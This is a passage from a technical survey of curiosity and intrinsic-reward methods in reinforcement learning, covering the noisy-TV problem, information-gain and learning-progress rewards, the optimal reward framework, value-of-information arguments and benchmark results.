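| Measure | Formula | What the agent stores and computes | What it pays for | Lamp; fair coin; trick coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 1/√N | A counter for every state; impossible with images | Rare states | Fades; fades more slowly; fades |
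| Pseudo-count | 1/√[ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)] | A density model, read before and after one training step | States unlike earlier ones | As for visit counts, if the model starts out ignorant |
| Per-episode novelty | 1 on the first visit, then 0 | A memory that empties after each episode | States new to this episode | 1 in total; 1 for each face; 1 in total |
| Surprise | −log₂ p | A world model; one comparison | Failed predictions, including random events | 0; 1 bit every toss; 1 bit once |
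| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | (η/2)‖predicted − actual features‖² | An encoder, an inverse model and a forward model | Failed predictions about things tied to the agent's actions | Ideally 0 for all three |
| Random Network Distillation | ‖predictor(x) − target(x)‖² | A frozen network and a trained one; very cheap | Unfamiliar observations | Fades for all three |
| Information gain | Σ posterior × log₂(posterior/prior) | A probability for every hypothesis; VIME approximates it with a mean and width for each weight | Changed beliefs about the rules | 0; 0; 1 bit once |
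| Ensemble disagreement | Variance of M forecasts | M predictors | Outcomes on which the models have not yet converged | 0; 0; positive until the models agree |
| Learning progress | Old error − new error | Two versions of the model, or a network that estimates the change | Improved predictions | 0; 0; 1 bit once |
| Compression progress | C(old, history) − C(new, history) | The whole history; two runs over it | Shorter explanations of past experience | 0; 0; 1 bit once, leaving out the model's own length |

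## Rewards that pay for noise instead of knowledge

### The noisy television

A fair coin gives 1 bit of surprise on every toss, however many times the robot has already tossed it. A television can give much more. Suppose the flat has one with 32 channels, and each press of the remote switches to a random channel. A perfect world model gives each channel a probability of 1/32, so every press gives −log₂(1/32) = 5 bits of surprise. Practice doesn't lower this, because the model already has the right probabilities.

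The reward from things the robot can learn shrinks as its model improves. An unfamiliar room might at first give more than the television's 5 bits a step, but reaching it might take twenty steps down a familiar hall. The hall gives no surprise, so the robot misses 20 × 5 = 100 bits it could have got from the television, and the room has to make up that loss before the trip is worthwhile. Once the whole flat is familiar, a robot rewarded for surprise can get no more reward elsewhere than it gets by staying at the television and using the remote control.

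Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that an outcome doesn't have to be truly random to keep earning a curiosity reward, as long as the world model can't predict it. Laundry in a washing machine obeys the laws of physics, but a robot looking through the glass door can't predict which sock will come round next.

The researchers had not seen the effect in their video game experiments, so they built a test for it. Their simulated maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal, which was worth one point. Agents with only this task reward never found the goal. Agents that also had a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents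 still learned to reach the goal consistently in long enough runs.

That is a milder result than the usual story, in which the agent stays in front of the television. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) cites the experiment as a case of an agent drawn to the television instead of looking for the goal. But the agents in the maze also had a task reward, which probably helped some of them break away. An agent rewarded only for surprise would not have had that help.

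The remote control defeats the filter that Pathak and colleagues designed to ignore things like leaves in a breeze. Their features keep only what helps to guess the agent's last action, so they should leave out a television that changes channel by itself. But to work out whether the agent pressed the button, the inverse model has to compare the channel before and after. The features must then include the channel, which the forward model can't predict. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites the maze as evidence of this weakness, and traces the general problem and the first proposed remedy to Schmidhuber's work in 1991.

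*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* proposes to reward only observations that take many steps to reach from those in memory. A new TV channel is one button press away from the old one, so it should earn little reward. This assumes that the agent can judge how many steps separate two images, which is hard when it has never seen one of them before.

### The dark room

A robot that understands the flat should predict it well, but rewarding accurate predictions would discourage it from exploring. If the reward is log₂ p, a perfect prediction earns zero and anything less earns a negative reward. The robot would lose 5 bits each time it pressed the television remote, and it would also lose reward by exploring an unfamiliar room. In a dark cupboard, it could predict black at every step and always be right, so its best policy would be to shut itself inside. Covering its cameras and standing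 still would work just as well.

Nagel (2023) notes in *Knowledge and surprise* that an agent that seeks learning progress would not stay at the television or in the cupboard. The robot's error does not change in either place. It is 5 bits at the television and 0 in the cupboard. Rewards for surprise and for accuracy fail in opposite directions because both depend on the size of the error.

People seem to avoid both extremes of predictability. Nagel cites experiments in which adults were most curious about trivia questions they felt moderately sure of answering, and infants were most attracted to moderately unpredictable events. But rewarding a robot for moderate surprise would still reward noise. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives an average of 0.47 bits of surprise per toss, less than a fair coin and more than a lamp that is always on, even after the robot has learned the odds.

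### The alarm machine

An agent can turn away from a television, so it may lose only time. In October 2026, Viteri and colleagues described a machine in which a badly chosen reward makes the agent lose something it can't get back. The machine has an alarm that either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, but the display stays off for good. If it plays, the display stays on, but it isn't told whether the alarm will ring. In both modes it can press buttons and will notice the alarm if it rings.

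The agent's choice of button sets the digit on the toy display, and a fair coin toss sets the colour. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it can't learn anything from the display. The only unknown is when, if ever, the alarm will ring. The agent gives a probability of 1/2 to "never", 1/4 to the first moment it could ring, 1/8 to the second, and so on.

Viteri and colleagues compare the two choices by asking whether the records from one could replace the records from the other. Their test uses a translator program that receives one agent's records and may toss coins, but isn't told when the alarm will ring. In every possible world, the program must produce records with the same probabilities as the other agent's.

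The program can easily translate inspection records into play records. It picks buttons by the playing agent's rule, works out the digits from the buttons, tosses coins for the colours and copies the alarm observations. The invented records have exactly the same probabilities as real ones.

In the other direction, the program has to supply the answer that inspection would have given. Suppose the alarm has been silent at a thousand checks. The playing agent's records look the same whether the alarm will never ring or will ring at check 1,001. The program must therefore answer in the same way in both worlds, and in at least one of them it will be wrong half the time or more. Waiting for another thousand checks doesn't help, since the alarm could be later still. If a policy inspects with probability s, the smallest error that a translator can guarantee across all worlds is

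error = (1 − s)/2

The error is zero for an agent that always inspects and one half for an agent that always plays, so inspecting is better exploration by this test.

A reward for surprise nevertheless leads the agent to play. The startup observation gives 2 bits of surprise whichever choice the agent makes, because there are four equally likely outcomes in both cases. After that, the active display gives 1 bit at every display step, because its colour is random, and the dark display gives none. With a discount factor of 0.99, playing earns about 50 bits more. Making the agent more patient doesn't help, because the advantage grows as the discount factor approaches 1.

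Count bonuses have a similar effect. An agent that inspects sees the same blank observation at every step of its life, with at most two exceptions. Over 10,000 steps, its bonuses add up to no more than 202, while an agent that plays can collect at least 278. Viteri and colleagues prove that if the scoring period is 64 steps or longer, every policy with the highest expected total plays.

Empowerment also favours playing, here because the agent can choose the digit on the active display, which gives it 1 bit of influence over what it sees. The dark display gives it none. Display steps alternate with alarm steps, so a playing agent averages half a bit per step. This result is a weaker objection to empowerment than the others are to counts and surprise, because the playing agent keeps an ability that the inspecting agent gives up, and empowerment is not defined as a measure of learning.

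Rewarding compression progress can fail on a different machine, which has two buttons. One shows a hidden fact about the world, coded as 0 or 1, and the other shows the result of a fair coin toss, coded the same way. After the agent's first press, the machine shows the same digit forever. The two records are equally easy to compress, so a compressor with no information about which button is which can't give more credit for the informative one. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the two ways to wire the buttons, a policy can earn the most compression progress possible without ever learning the fact.

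### Three facts or four

An agent rewarded for changes in its beliefs gets nothing from the alarm machine's display, because the digits and colours don't change its beliefs about the alarm. Viteri and colleagues examine four such rewards, all of which favour inspection with any discount factor below 1. The four differ in how they add up a series of changes, which matters when an agent can learn in stages.

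The second example has four unknown yes-or-no facts, which make sixteen equally likely worlds. The agent can learn all four facts at once, or learn three one at a time and permanently lose the chance to learn the fourth. The table gives the total undiscounted reward.

| Reward for each change of belief | Four facts at once | Three facts in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
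| Brier: sum of squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger: sum of squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute: sum of the sizes of the changes in probability | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The absolute reward is the easiest to check by hand. Each world starts with a probability of 1/16. The first fact rules out eight worlds, so their probabilities fall to 0 and the other eight rise to 1/8. All sixteen change by 1/16, for a total of 1. The second and third facts also add 1 each. If the agent instead learns everything at once, one world's probability rises by 15/16 and the other fifteen fall by 1/16 each, for a total of 15/8. No single update can score more than 2, so the agent earns more by learning the three facts one at a time, even though they still leave two worlds possible.

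The absolute reward adds up every change in the agent's beliefs, whether or not they end up far from where they started. Expected information gain depends only on the starting and final beliefs, so dividing the same evidence into stages doesn't change the total. The Hellinger and absolute rewards still favour the three facts when later rewards count for less, at any discount factor of 0.9 or higher.

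If there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent rules out none of them in advance, undiscounted information gain always favours the policy that explores better. The theorem that proves this also covers the Brier reward, and any other reward whose expected total is the rise in a fixed score of how settled the agent's beliefs are. The score can be any continuous, strictly convex function of the probabilities.

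The theorem needs a least likely world. If that world has probability a, an average translation error of ε means an error of at most ε/a in any single world. With sixteen equally likely worlds, an average error of 0.1% means an error of at most 1.6% in any one of them. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds with probabilities that shrink towards zero, so the average error can be tiny even when the error in an unlikely world is large. After ten silent checks, a playing agent puts the chance that the alarm will ever ring at only 1 in 1,025. Given unlimited time, a playing agent expects to gain 2 bits in total, the same as an inspecting agent, so undiscounted information gain no longer distinguishes them. Discounting restores the advantage of inspection because inspecting gives the answer sooner.

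Even with finitely many worlds, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent can find out everything. If its first action can reveal either of two hidden facts but not both, every policy misses something. The theorem also concerns the policy with the highest total, which a learning algorithm may never find. Viteri and colleagues construct a score that rewards every improvement in exploration for any set of worlds, but no algorithm can calculate it in general. A version for short interactions beat the Brier reward on 18 of 22 small problems, with two ties and two losses. On an earlier benchmark with criteria fixed in advance, their approach never beat the Brier reward.

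### Agents that seek only knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) defines an agent whose only reward is information gain and shows that it doesn't treat noise as information. The agent also avoids actions that lead into traps it can't escape, presumably because it would have little left to learn there.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) compares this knowledge-seeking agent with two that seek unlikely observations. All three move around a ten-by-ten grid, where one square has a dispenser that gives a reward three times in four. Once an agent knows the grid, it can predict everything except the dispenser, which gives an average of 0.81 bits of surprise per visit. The agents that seek unlikely observations therefore stay there, while the knowledge-seeking agent has nothing left to learn and wanders at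 random. The knowledge-seeking agent explored only marginally better than the others when the agents considered a narrow range of possible grids, but considerably better when the range was wider.

The knowledge-seeking agent needs a list of hypotheses that includes the true world, and it must update the probability of each one by Bayes' rule. The list can be infinite if its entries can be numbered. This is a useful ideal, but a robot with cameras can't write down every way a flat might work. An agent that is indifferent to noise also may still not choose the best evidence. Orseau and colleagues also proposed the Hellinger and absolute rewards, which favour learning three facts over learning four. As Viteri and colleagues explain, the 2013 guarantee concerns predictions of what could happen from the agent's present position. An agent that has chosen the three facts can meet that standard because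 it can no longer do anything that would reveal the fourth.

### Estimating noise and progress

A robot with a neural world model has to approximate these ideals. One option is to estimate the noise and subtract it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* does this with the Aleatoric Mapping Agent, whose network predicts both the next observation and how much error to expect from randomness. The reward is the actual error minus a multiple of the predicted noise, and at the television the two should eventually cancel out. The method assumes that the agent can learn how noisy something is before wasting much time on it.

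Learning Progress Monitoring, the method in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, doesn't estimate noise separately. Its world model retrains at regular intervals. A second network, the error model, trains on the errors that the previous version of the world model made, and learns to predict how large they were on average for a given observation and action. The reward is

curiosity term = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the present model

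Suppose the robot has just learned how a cupboard door swings, and its error has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2. The reward is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. At the television, the previous and present errors are about equal, so the reward averages roughly zero.

Keeping the old world model and running it on the new observation would be simpler, but the old model's prediction can be accurate by luck, and the robot would then get a negative reward even though it had learned something. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* proves that this can happen and that using the expected error prevents it.

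The first experiment used images of handwritten digits. One image of a 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a random image of a digit from 2 to 9. Under Learning Progress Monitoring, the rewards for both fell to zero after about 150 training steps. Under the Aleatoric Mapping Agent, this took about 400 steps, and the two rewards differed until then. A third method, EDT, rewards images that seem many steps away from those in memory, much like the reachability idea for the television. It kept giving more reward for the random images throughout the experiment.

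The researchers then placed agents with no task reward in a simulated maze of three rooms and 2,176 places. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it stood still. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than agents using any other method in either version. In the maze without noise, agents using EDT visited the most places, 1,276, slightly more than those using Learning Progress Monitoring.

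The method's drawback is clearer in *Mountain Car*, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent reached. Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.5%, while ensemble disagreement covered 91.2% and the inverse-model features of Pathak and colleagues 90.9%. The researchers then added an action that froze the car and returned random readings. Learning Progress Monitoring fell to 67.0%, ensemble disagreement to 61.0% and the inverse-model features to 12.8%. Learning Progress Monitoring's lead over ensemble disagreement is uncertain, because each method had five runs and its own results had a spread of almost 15 points. The collapse of the inverse-model features is hard to doubt and is another example of the remote-control problem.

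Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest score in four of six tests on three Atari games, each played with and without noise. In *Space Invaders*, noise lowered its score by 3.9%, while the method that had done best without noise lost its entire score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Learning Progress Monitoring reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, while Random Network Distillation needed 50 million.

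These experiments are better evidence than the theorem that comes with them. Under the theorem's assumptions, the reward is at least proportional to information gain, and is zero only when information gain is zero. But the theorem assumes that observations carry independent noise of the same size everywhere. A television in an otherwise quiet flat is noisy in only one place, so the theorem doesn't cover the example the problem is named after. The method also assumes that the world model improves soon after the agent encounters something learnable, so a robot that needs a hundred examples before its errors start to fall gets almost no reward until then.

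### Predictors that learn from their input

The sequence models that Elmoznino and colleagues use can learn new rules from their input without retraining, an ability called in-context learning. The researchers' reward compares predictions made with and without an observation. They tested it on experiments like the coin tosses, where it approaches information gain as the records get longer.

In one test, the agent chose where to sample an unknown function, and some regions gave much noisier readings than others. An agent rewarded for surprise went to the noisy regions and ended up with worse estimates than one that sampled at random. In the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, an agent rewarded for surprise did almost as well as one trained directly for the task. When the researchers added a colour that scrambled the feedback, the agent rewarded for surprise did worse than random guessing, while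 the comparison reward still worked well.

The reward has no such guarantee in a flat, where what the robot sees now affects what it will see next. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no formula of this kind can match information gain in every environment. They construct environments in which the formula gives the same average reward, although the information gain differs.

The reward proposed by Elmoznino and colleagues can also go wrong in the television example. Suppose the robot presses the remote once and then just watches. The new channel teaches it nothing about remote controls but lets the model predict the next view, which would otherwise be any of 32 equally likely channels. Their formula gives the robot 5 bits for this, and the robot can get the same reward again by pressing the button and watching for another step. In theory, an agent could avoid this problem by testing each observation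 only against events in the very distant future, over an endless record, but they don't consider that practical.

Even for experiments like the coin tosses, the proof assumes that the sequence model predicts like a perfect Bayesian reasoner. The researchers trained theirs on records from agents that acted at random, but a curious agent produces different records. They warn that the model's predictions get worse on these, and that large models trained on broad data are often poorly calibrated to begin with.

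## The case for rewarding learning, and the reply that good planning is enough

A designer who only wants the tables cleared might still reward a robot for learning about the flat. The usual argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Task reward is often too rare to learn from.
2. An agent with limited time, memory and foresight can't work out in advance what knowledge will prove useful.
3. Some general measure of learning tracks that usefulness across many environments.

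If all three hold, a curiosity term should help the robot do the task itself better. Critics reply that an agent that plans well will look for useful information anyway, because that information helps it earn task reward.

The first premise is the easiest to accept, because random actions rarely load the dishwasher. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) notes that many learning algorithms can explore poorly if they maximise a sparse task reward directly. But this only shows that the robot needs some extra guidance. A designer who knows roughly how to succeed could reward it for getting closer to the dishwasher. Such rewards fail when the designer has the route wrong. In *Mountain Car*, the car must first back up the opposite slope, so a reward for approaching the goal would encourage it to start in the wrong direction. A curiosity term doesn't require the designer to know the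 route.

### Searching for the best reward

The argument implies that an agent can do better by the designer's standard if it learns from a different one. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a search problem, now known as the optimal reward framework. The designer picks a fitness measure F, which scores an agent's whole life, for instance by the number of meals it ate. The designer also picks a range of environments and a set R of candidate reward functions. The same kind of agent then lives many lives with each candidate, and

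best reward = the r in R with the highest average F(life of an agent that learns from r)

The designer uses only F to judge an agent that learns only from r. If R includes a reward based only on fitness, the best reward in R can't do worse than that one. This guarantee depends on searching R for the best reward, so it doesn't cover a curiosity term that a designer adds on a hunch.

In one experiment, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink thirst returned with probability 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lives of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being only hungry, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Every reward function that beat the best meals-only reward penalised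 thirst. The size of the penalty also mattered, because some penalties kept the agent well watered but led it to eat less. With unlimited time, the agent could have learned from meals alone that it had to drink, but the penalty saved it part of that time.

A second experiment comes closer to curiosity. The corners now held two boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it one step after opening the box. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 per step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent could not gain fitness during that half. In the best of the roughly 54,000 reward functions searched, a hungry agent usually got −0.05 per step, but only −0.01 when it had just opened a box. This agent spent the foodless half of its life opening boxes, and when food appeared, it began eating at nearly its full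 rate. At that point, an agent with the best meals-only reward still had to learn that boxes were worth opening.

The best meals-only reward in that comparison also encouraged exploration, though it gave nothing for opening boxes. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it gave a small penalty for every hungry step. The agent's value estimates started near zero, so any action it tried turned out worse than estimated, and untried actions looked better. A version that gave zero for hungry steps lacked this effect and did far worse.

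The winning reward is also defined in terms of boxes, so it isn't a general measure of learning. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) gives more direct support for curiosity. Its method adjusts a reward function over many lifetimes, and a reward for seeking information emerged when information was useful for the tasks.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic as a matter of degree

Singh and colleagues conclude that no sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. The search selects both kinds because they raise fitness, but they differ in how directly they do so. Eating raises fitness at once. Drinking makes later meals possible, and opening an empty box helps only if food arrives thousands of steps later. In animals, sex is more closely tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. Barto, Singh and Lewis also place the two kinds of reward on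 a continuum in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*.

The continuum is compatible with Oudeyer and Kaplan's rewiring test, because the continuum classifies a reward by how it came to be useful and the test classifies it by how the agent computes it. The box reward fails the test because its formula has to identify which signal means "half-open", although the resulting behaviour looks like play. A designer deciding whether to add a curiosity term needs the continuum, since a reward can be intrinsic by the rewiring test and still fail to help the agent with its task.

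### What limited agents gain

The second premise concerns the agent's limits. Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood the world would do best by valuing only its number of descendants. Valuing food or sex for their own sake helps an agent without this understanding.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested the idea by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. A simulated bird searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, and each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The bird could see the worm, but might need to plan up to eight steps ahead to reach it. Besides a reward for worms, the search could use a bonus for actions the bird hadn't taken recently:

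bonus = 1 − 1/c

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. Repeating an action after one step earns a bonus of 0, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9. Unlike a bonus based on visit counts, this one recovers if the bird stays away.

The extra reward helped a great deal at intermediate planning depths, sometimes as much as planning at least two steps further ahead. It made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan and acted at random. It also stopped helping at a depth of eight, because the bird could then plan all the way to any worm. This is good evidence for both sides of the argument, since the extra reward made up for weak planning but was useless once planning was good enough.

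Planning far ahead wasn't sufficient when the bird couldn't see the worm from a distance. Sorg and colleagues gave it unlimited planning depth but a model that took its current observation for the whole state of the world, so it couldn't remember which corridors it had already checked. The average number of worms per 1,000 steps was:

| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Plans with worm reward only | 0.0086 |
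| Acts at random | 6.0 |
| Plans with worm reward and recency bonus | 74.5 |
| Plans with a model that remembers checked corridors | 115.3 |

The bird with only the worm reward got stuck because its model predicted food where it had eaten before. The bonus got it moving again and recovered about two thirds of what the better planner achieved. A designer who has the better planner should use it.

### Does one measure work everywhere?

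The third premise is the weakest. A bonus for novelty or surprise can reward things that don't help with the task, as with the noisy television. In another of Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the bird's position sensor couldn't tell apart two squares in a dark room, so its model never learned how to cross. With only the worm reward, the bird kept going in and out on the same side. Sorg and colleagues then searched for the best reward, allowing either a bonus or a penalty for being where the model kept making systematic errors. The best reward included a heavy penalty for those errors (a weight of −0.963), a reward for worms (0.267) and a small bonus for rarely tried actions (0.047). The penalty discouraged the bird from staying where it had failed to learn, so it walked around the room and ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, up from 13.8.

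The same weights also worked in a different world, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. The bird got 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps with these weights, 80.6 with weights chosen for that world, and 33.5 with the worm reward alone. This supports the third premise, but the two worlds are small and were built to resemble each other.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) ran a harder test, searching for a reward that could include bonuses for new views, for picking up or dropping objects, and for opening or closing doors and boxes. On a task not used in the search, the chosen reward beat both the task reward alone and a per-episode novelty bonus, but only 4 of 20 training runs learned to solve the task reliably. With a hand-designed reward specific to keys and locked doors, all 20 did. A general reward for exploring can therefore help on a new task and still do much worse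 than a reward based on a little knowledge of that task. The search also left the agent open to an exploit that the search hadn't included.

### Two levers

The critics' reply rests on the value of information, which is how much better an agent expects to do at its existing goals after learning something. Suppose a robot can pull one of two levers. Lever A always gives a reward of 5. There is a 0.4 probability that lever B always gives 10; otherwise it always gives 0. With only one pull, the robot should choose A, because B's expected reward is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

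With ten pulls, the robot can try B once and then decide. If B pays 10, the robot keeps pulling it and collects 100. If B pays nothing, it collects 45 from nine pulls of A. The two plans compare as follows:

always A = 10 × 5 = 50

try B first = 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 45 = 67

A robot that maximises its expected task reward therefore tries B, although it gets no reward for learning. Even with two pulls, it would try B first, because that is worth 11, compared with 10 otherwise.

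A curiosity term can't make this distinction by itself. The first pull of B gives an expected information gain of 0.97 bits, however many pulls remain. Suppose the robot looks only one pull ahead and adds β × 0.97 to the 4 points it expects from B. It then tries B if β is greater than about 1.03. Trying B is right with ten pulls left but wrong on the last pull, so no fixed β works in both cases. The term also doesn't measure whether the information is useful. If the good version of B paid only 4, the first pull would still give 0.97 bits, but the information would be worth nothing because no result could make B better than A.

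Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the idea from levers to any environment. Their ideal planner treats everything it has observed as part of its present state, so when it compares plans it includes what it would learn on the way. They define

value of information = best expected return with present knowledge − best expected return with initial beliefs

and compare the two from the same place. In the lever example, if B has just paid 10, the nine remaining pulls are worth 90. With its initial beliefs, the robot would expect 60 from nine pulls, so the information is worth 30. If B has paid nothing, the remaining pulls are worth 45 and the figure is −15, because the robot has had bad news. The average is 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 15 = 3 points. Trying B costs 1 point on the first pull, so it's worth doing.

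Even an ideal planner may stay ignorant. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, with a 10% chance that the next bush has better food. If the caterpillar discounts the future heavily enough, its best plan is to stay on the weed and never check the bush. A designer who wants a robot to know the flat thoroughly, whether or not the knowledge is useful, has to make learning about the flat part of the robot's goal.

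Common reinforcement learning algorithms don't take the value of information into account, and Lidayan and colleagues say this is why bonuses are popular. So the reply describes what an agent would do if it planned well enough, and many trained agents don't.

### Learning to explore from task reward

An agent can learn to explore without being programmed to calculate the value of information. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained a small language model to choose among three levers, with no bonus for exploring. The levers' odds stayed the same for 30 rounds on average, and the model could see earlier results. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is always knowing the best lever, it scored 0.70. Thompson sampling, a standard method that uses past results to draw a random estimate of each lever's odds and pulls the lever with the highest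 estimate, scored 0.61. When new odds could be drawn after every round, so that information had no later use, the model scored 0.04. It did no better than chance when the researchers cut its memory to a few recent results.

Unexpectedly, the model still explored the levers when training counted only the reward of the current round. Rentschler and Roberts suspect that the model's estimates vary with the details of the record, which would have much the same effect as Thompson sampling, but they haven't established this. Later reward did matter in a small maze with holes to avoid, where the model scored 0.67 when training counted later rounds and 0.41 when it didn't.

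These results are evidence against the view that exploration always needs its own reward. However, the training data came from random actions, which find the reward in such small worlds but almost never in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The experiments show that a trained agent can explore for the sake of the task, but they don't show how an agent should find the task reward during training.

### Curiosity as one method among several

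Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the reply to superintelligence in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are answering the hope that any sufficiently intelligent AI would develop humanlike curiosity because it would have to learn about the world. They call this a false dilemma, because an AI can investigate things without delighting in discovery. It needs some way of finding valuable information, and human curiosity is only one such way.

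An obvious objection is that nobody can calculate the value of information whose use they can't foresee. Someone might poke at an odd patch of dirt for no reason and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the urge to poke at dirt reflects a long evolutionary record of what was worth investigating. An AI could study such cases and learn the general idea that information can turn out to be useful in unforeseen ways. It might then always investigate strange squawking in the bathroom, look into discoloured ground only when that takes little effort, and adjust this policy based on the results. It might also choose what to investigate better than people do, since people often find a story about Thor more appealing than the mathematics of lightning.

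They also doubt that such an AI would give itself a love of discovery. A chess player protects pawns when this helps to win, and would probably play worse after becoming fond of them. People open car doors to get into cars, and have no reason to want a drug that makes them enjoy opening the doors. An AI that began with a curiosity drive might even replace it with something more efficient.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI would most likely have a purely instrumental calculation in place of human curiosity, but they allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring might develop its own instincts about what to investigate. Their argument is convincing against the claim that intelligence must bring humanlike curiosity with it. It has less bearing on the designer's question, because it assumes a mind that can already generalise well from past discoveries, and a robot at the start of training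 has none.

### What exact planning costs

Exact planning is possible only in small problems. A robot with four actions, each with two possible outcomes, has 8 cases to consider one step ahead, about a billion ten steps ahead and about 10¹⁸ twenty steps ahead. Loading the dishwasher took twenty correct choices, and a camera can return far more than two readings after each action.

Some planning problems have shortcuts. If two levers each pay or don't pay at random, a planner needs to track only the number of wins and losses for each. After ten pulls there are 286 possible sets of tallies, which a computer can easily handle. With ten levers and a hundred pulls there are about 5 × 10²¹. In the 1970s, the mathematician John Gittins showed that if the levers are independent and the discount factor is fixed, a planner can avoid working through all of these by calculating a separate index for each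 lever. This method doesn't work in a flat, where walking to one door takes the robot away from another.

A planner also needs reasonable initial beliefs. If the robot put the chance that B gives points at 0.05 when it should be 0.4, it would expect 47.75 points from trying B first and 50 from pulling A ten times. It would choose A every time and never discover the mistake. A visit-count bonus doesn't depend on this belief, so a large enough β would make the robot try B anyway.

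Simple bonuses can come close to ideal planning. Sorg and colleagues cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that, with a bonus inversely proportional to the number of visits, an agent catches up with the ideal planner in a number of steps that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This is compatible with the theorem that a bonus falling as 1/N can end exploration too soon, because that theorem compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. The ideal planner may also never find that policy, as the caterpillar example shows.

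Exact planning takes a lot of computation, but that doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, since the policy for squawks and patches of dirt is a rule of thumb too. Any realistic agent has to use an approximation. The designer can write one into the reward, or the agent can learn one once it has enough experience.

### Needed early, dispensable later

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes a middle position. He thinks a curiosity term is probably essential early in training if the environment is complex, but that designers could plausibly switch it off without making the AI less capable once the AI is intelligent enough to reflect on its own thinking. People sometimes seek information without curiosity, for example when they read a boring book because it will help them do something they want to do. Byrnes would prefer an AI to seek information in this way, partly because he thinks a drive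 to satisfy its own curiosity could conflict with what people want.

One critic objected that situations keep changing in small ways. An AI with its curiosity switched off might fail to notice a fire hose, or the heat of the floor, while trying to rescue someone from a burning house. Byrnes answered with an analogy from chess. AlphaZero plays very well without a built-in drive to protect its queen, even though the queen is so important and positions vary so much, having learned from experience when losing a queen is bad. Similarly, Byrnes argued, a sufficiently intelligent AI would notice if it was obviously failing to update its plans, and would correct the problem.

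The analogy is weaker for an agent early in training. Every chess game ends in a result, so AlphaZero learns how much losing a queen lowers its chance of winning, but a robot that never opens a cupboard doesn't learn what it has missed. To make up for this, the robot has to recognize that it hasn't checked the cupboard and estimate from other cupboards what might be inside. It can do this once it plans well, but not as a beginner, which is why Byrnes's position is more plausible than either extreme.

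Designers still have to work out when to switch the curiosity term off. Good scores in familiar flats wouldn't show that it is no longer needed, because the robot may be relying on what curiosity has already taught it. The robot may also keep opening cupboards out of habit, since removing a reward doesn't erase the policy it trained. A better test would be to continue training one copy without the term, then put it in unfamiliar flats where the task depends on finding something out.

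## What experiments show about adding a curiosity term

Researchers mostly use four measures to judge whether a curiosity term helps. The task score counts the points the agent earns at the job itself. Coverage is the share of the environment it has visited. Sample efficiency is how little experience it needs to do well. The fourth measure is how well it does on a task that it gets only after it has explored. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) adds robustness, which is whether the same settings, such as one value of β, work in many environments.

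These measures can give different results. A robot may have been in every room of the flat without clearing any tables. Burda and colleagues saw a milder version of this in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In one version of their agent, future curiosity rewards still counted after a "game over", so the only penalty for dying was the time it took to get back to where it had been. This agent found more rooms than one whose curiosity rewards ended at death, but the two had about the same average score.

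### Montezuma's Revenge

The first deep reinforcement learning agents explored this game by occasionally taking random actions. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) recounts that one of them scored 0 after 200 million frames. Bellemare and colleagues used pseudo-counts to train an agent that moved reliably through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames. One run reached 6,600 points.

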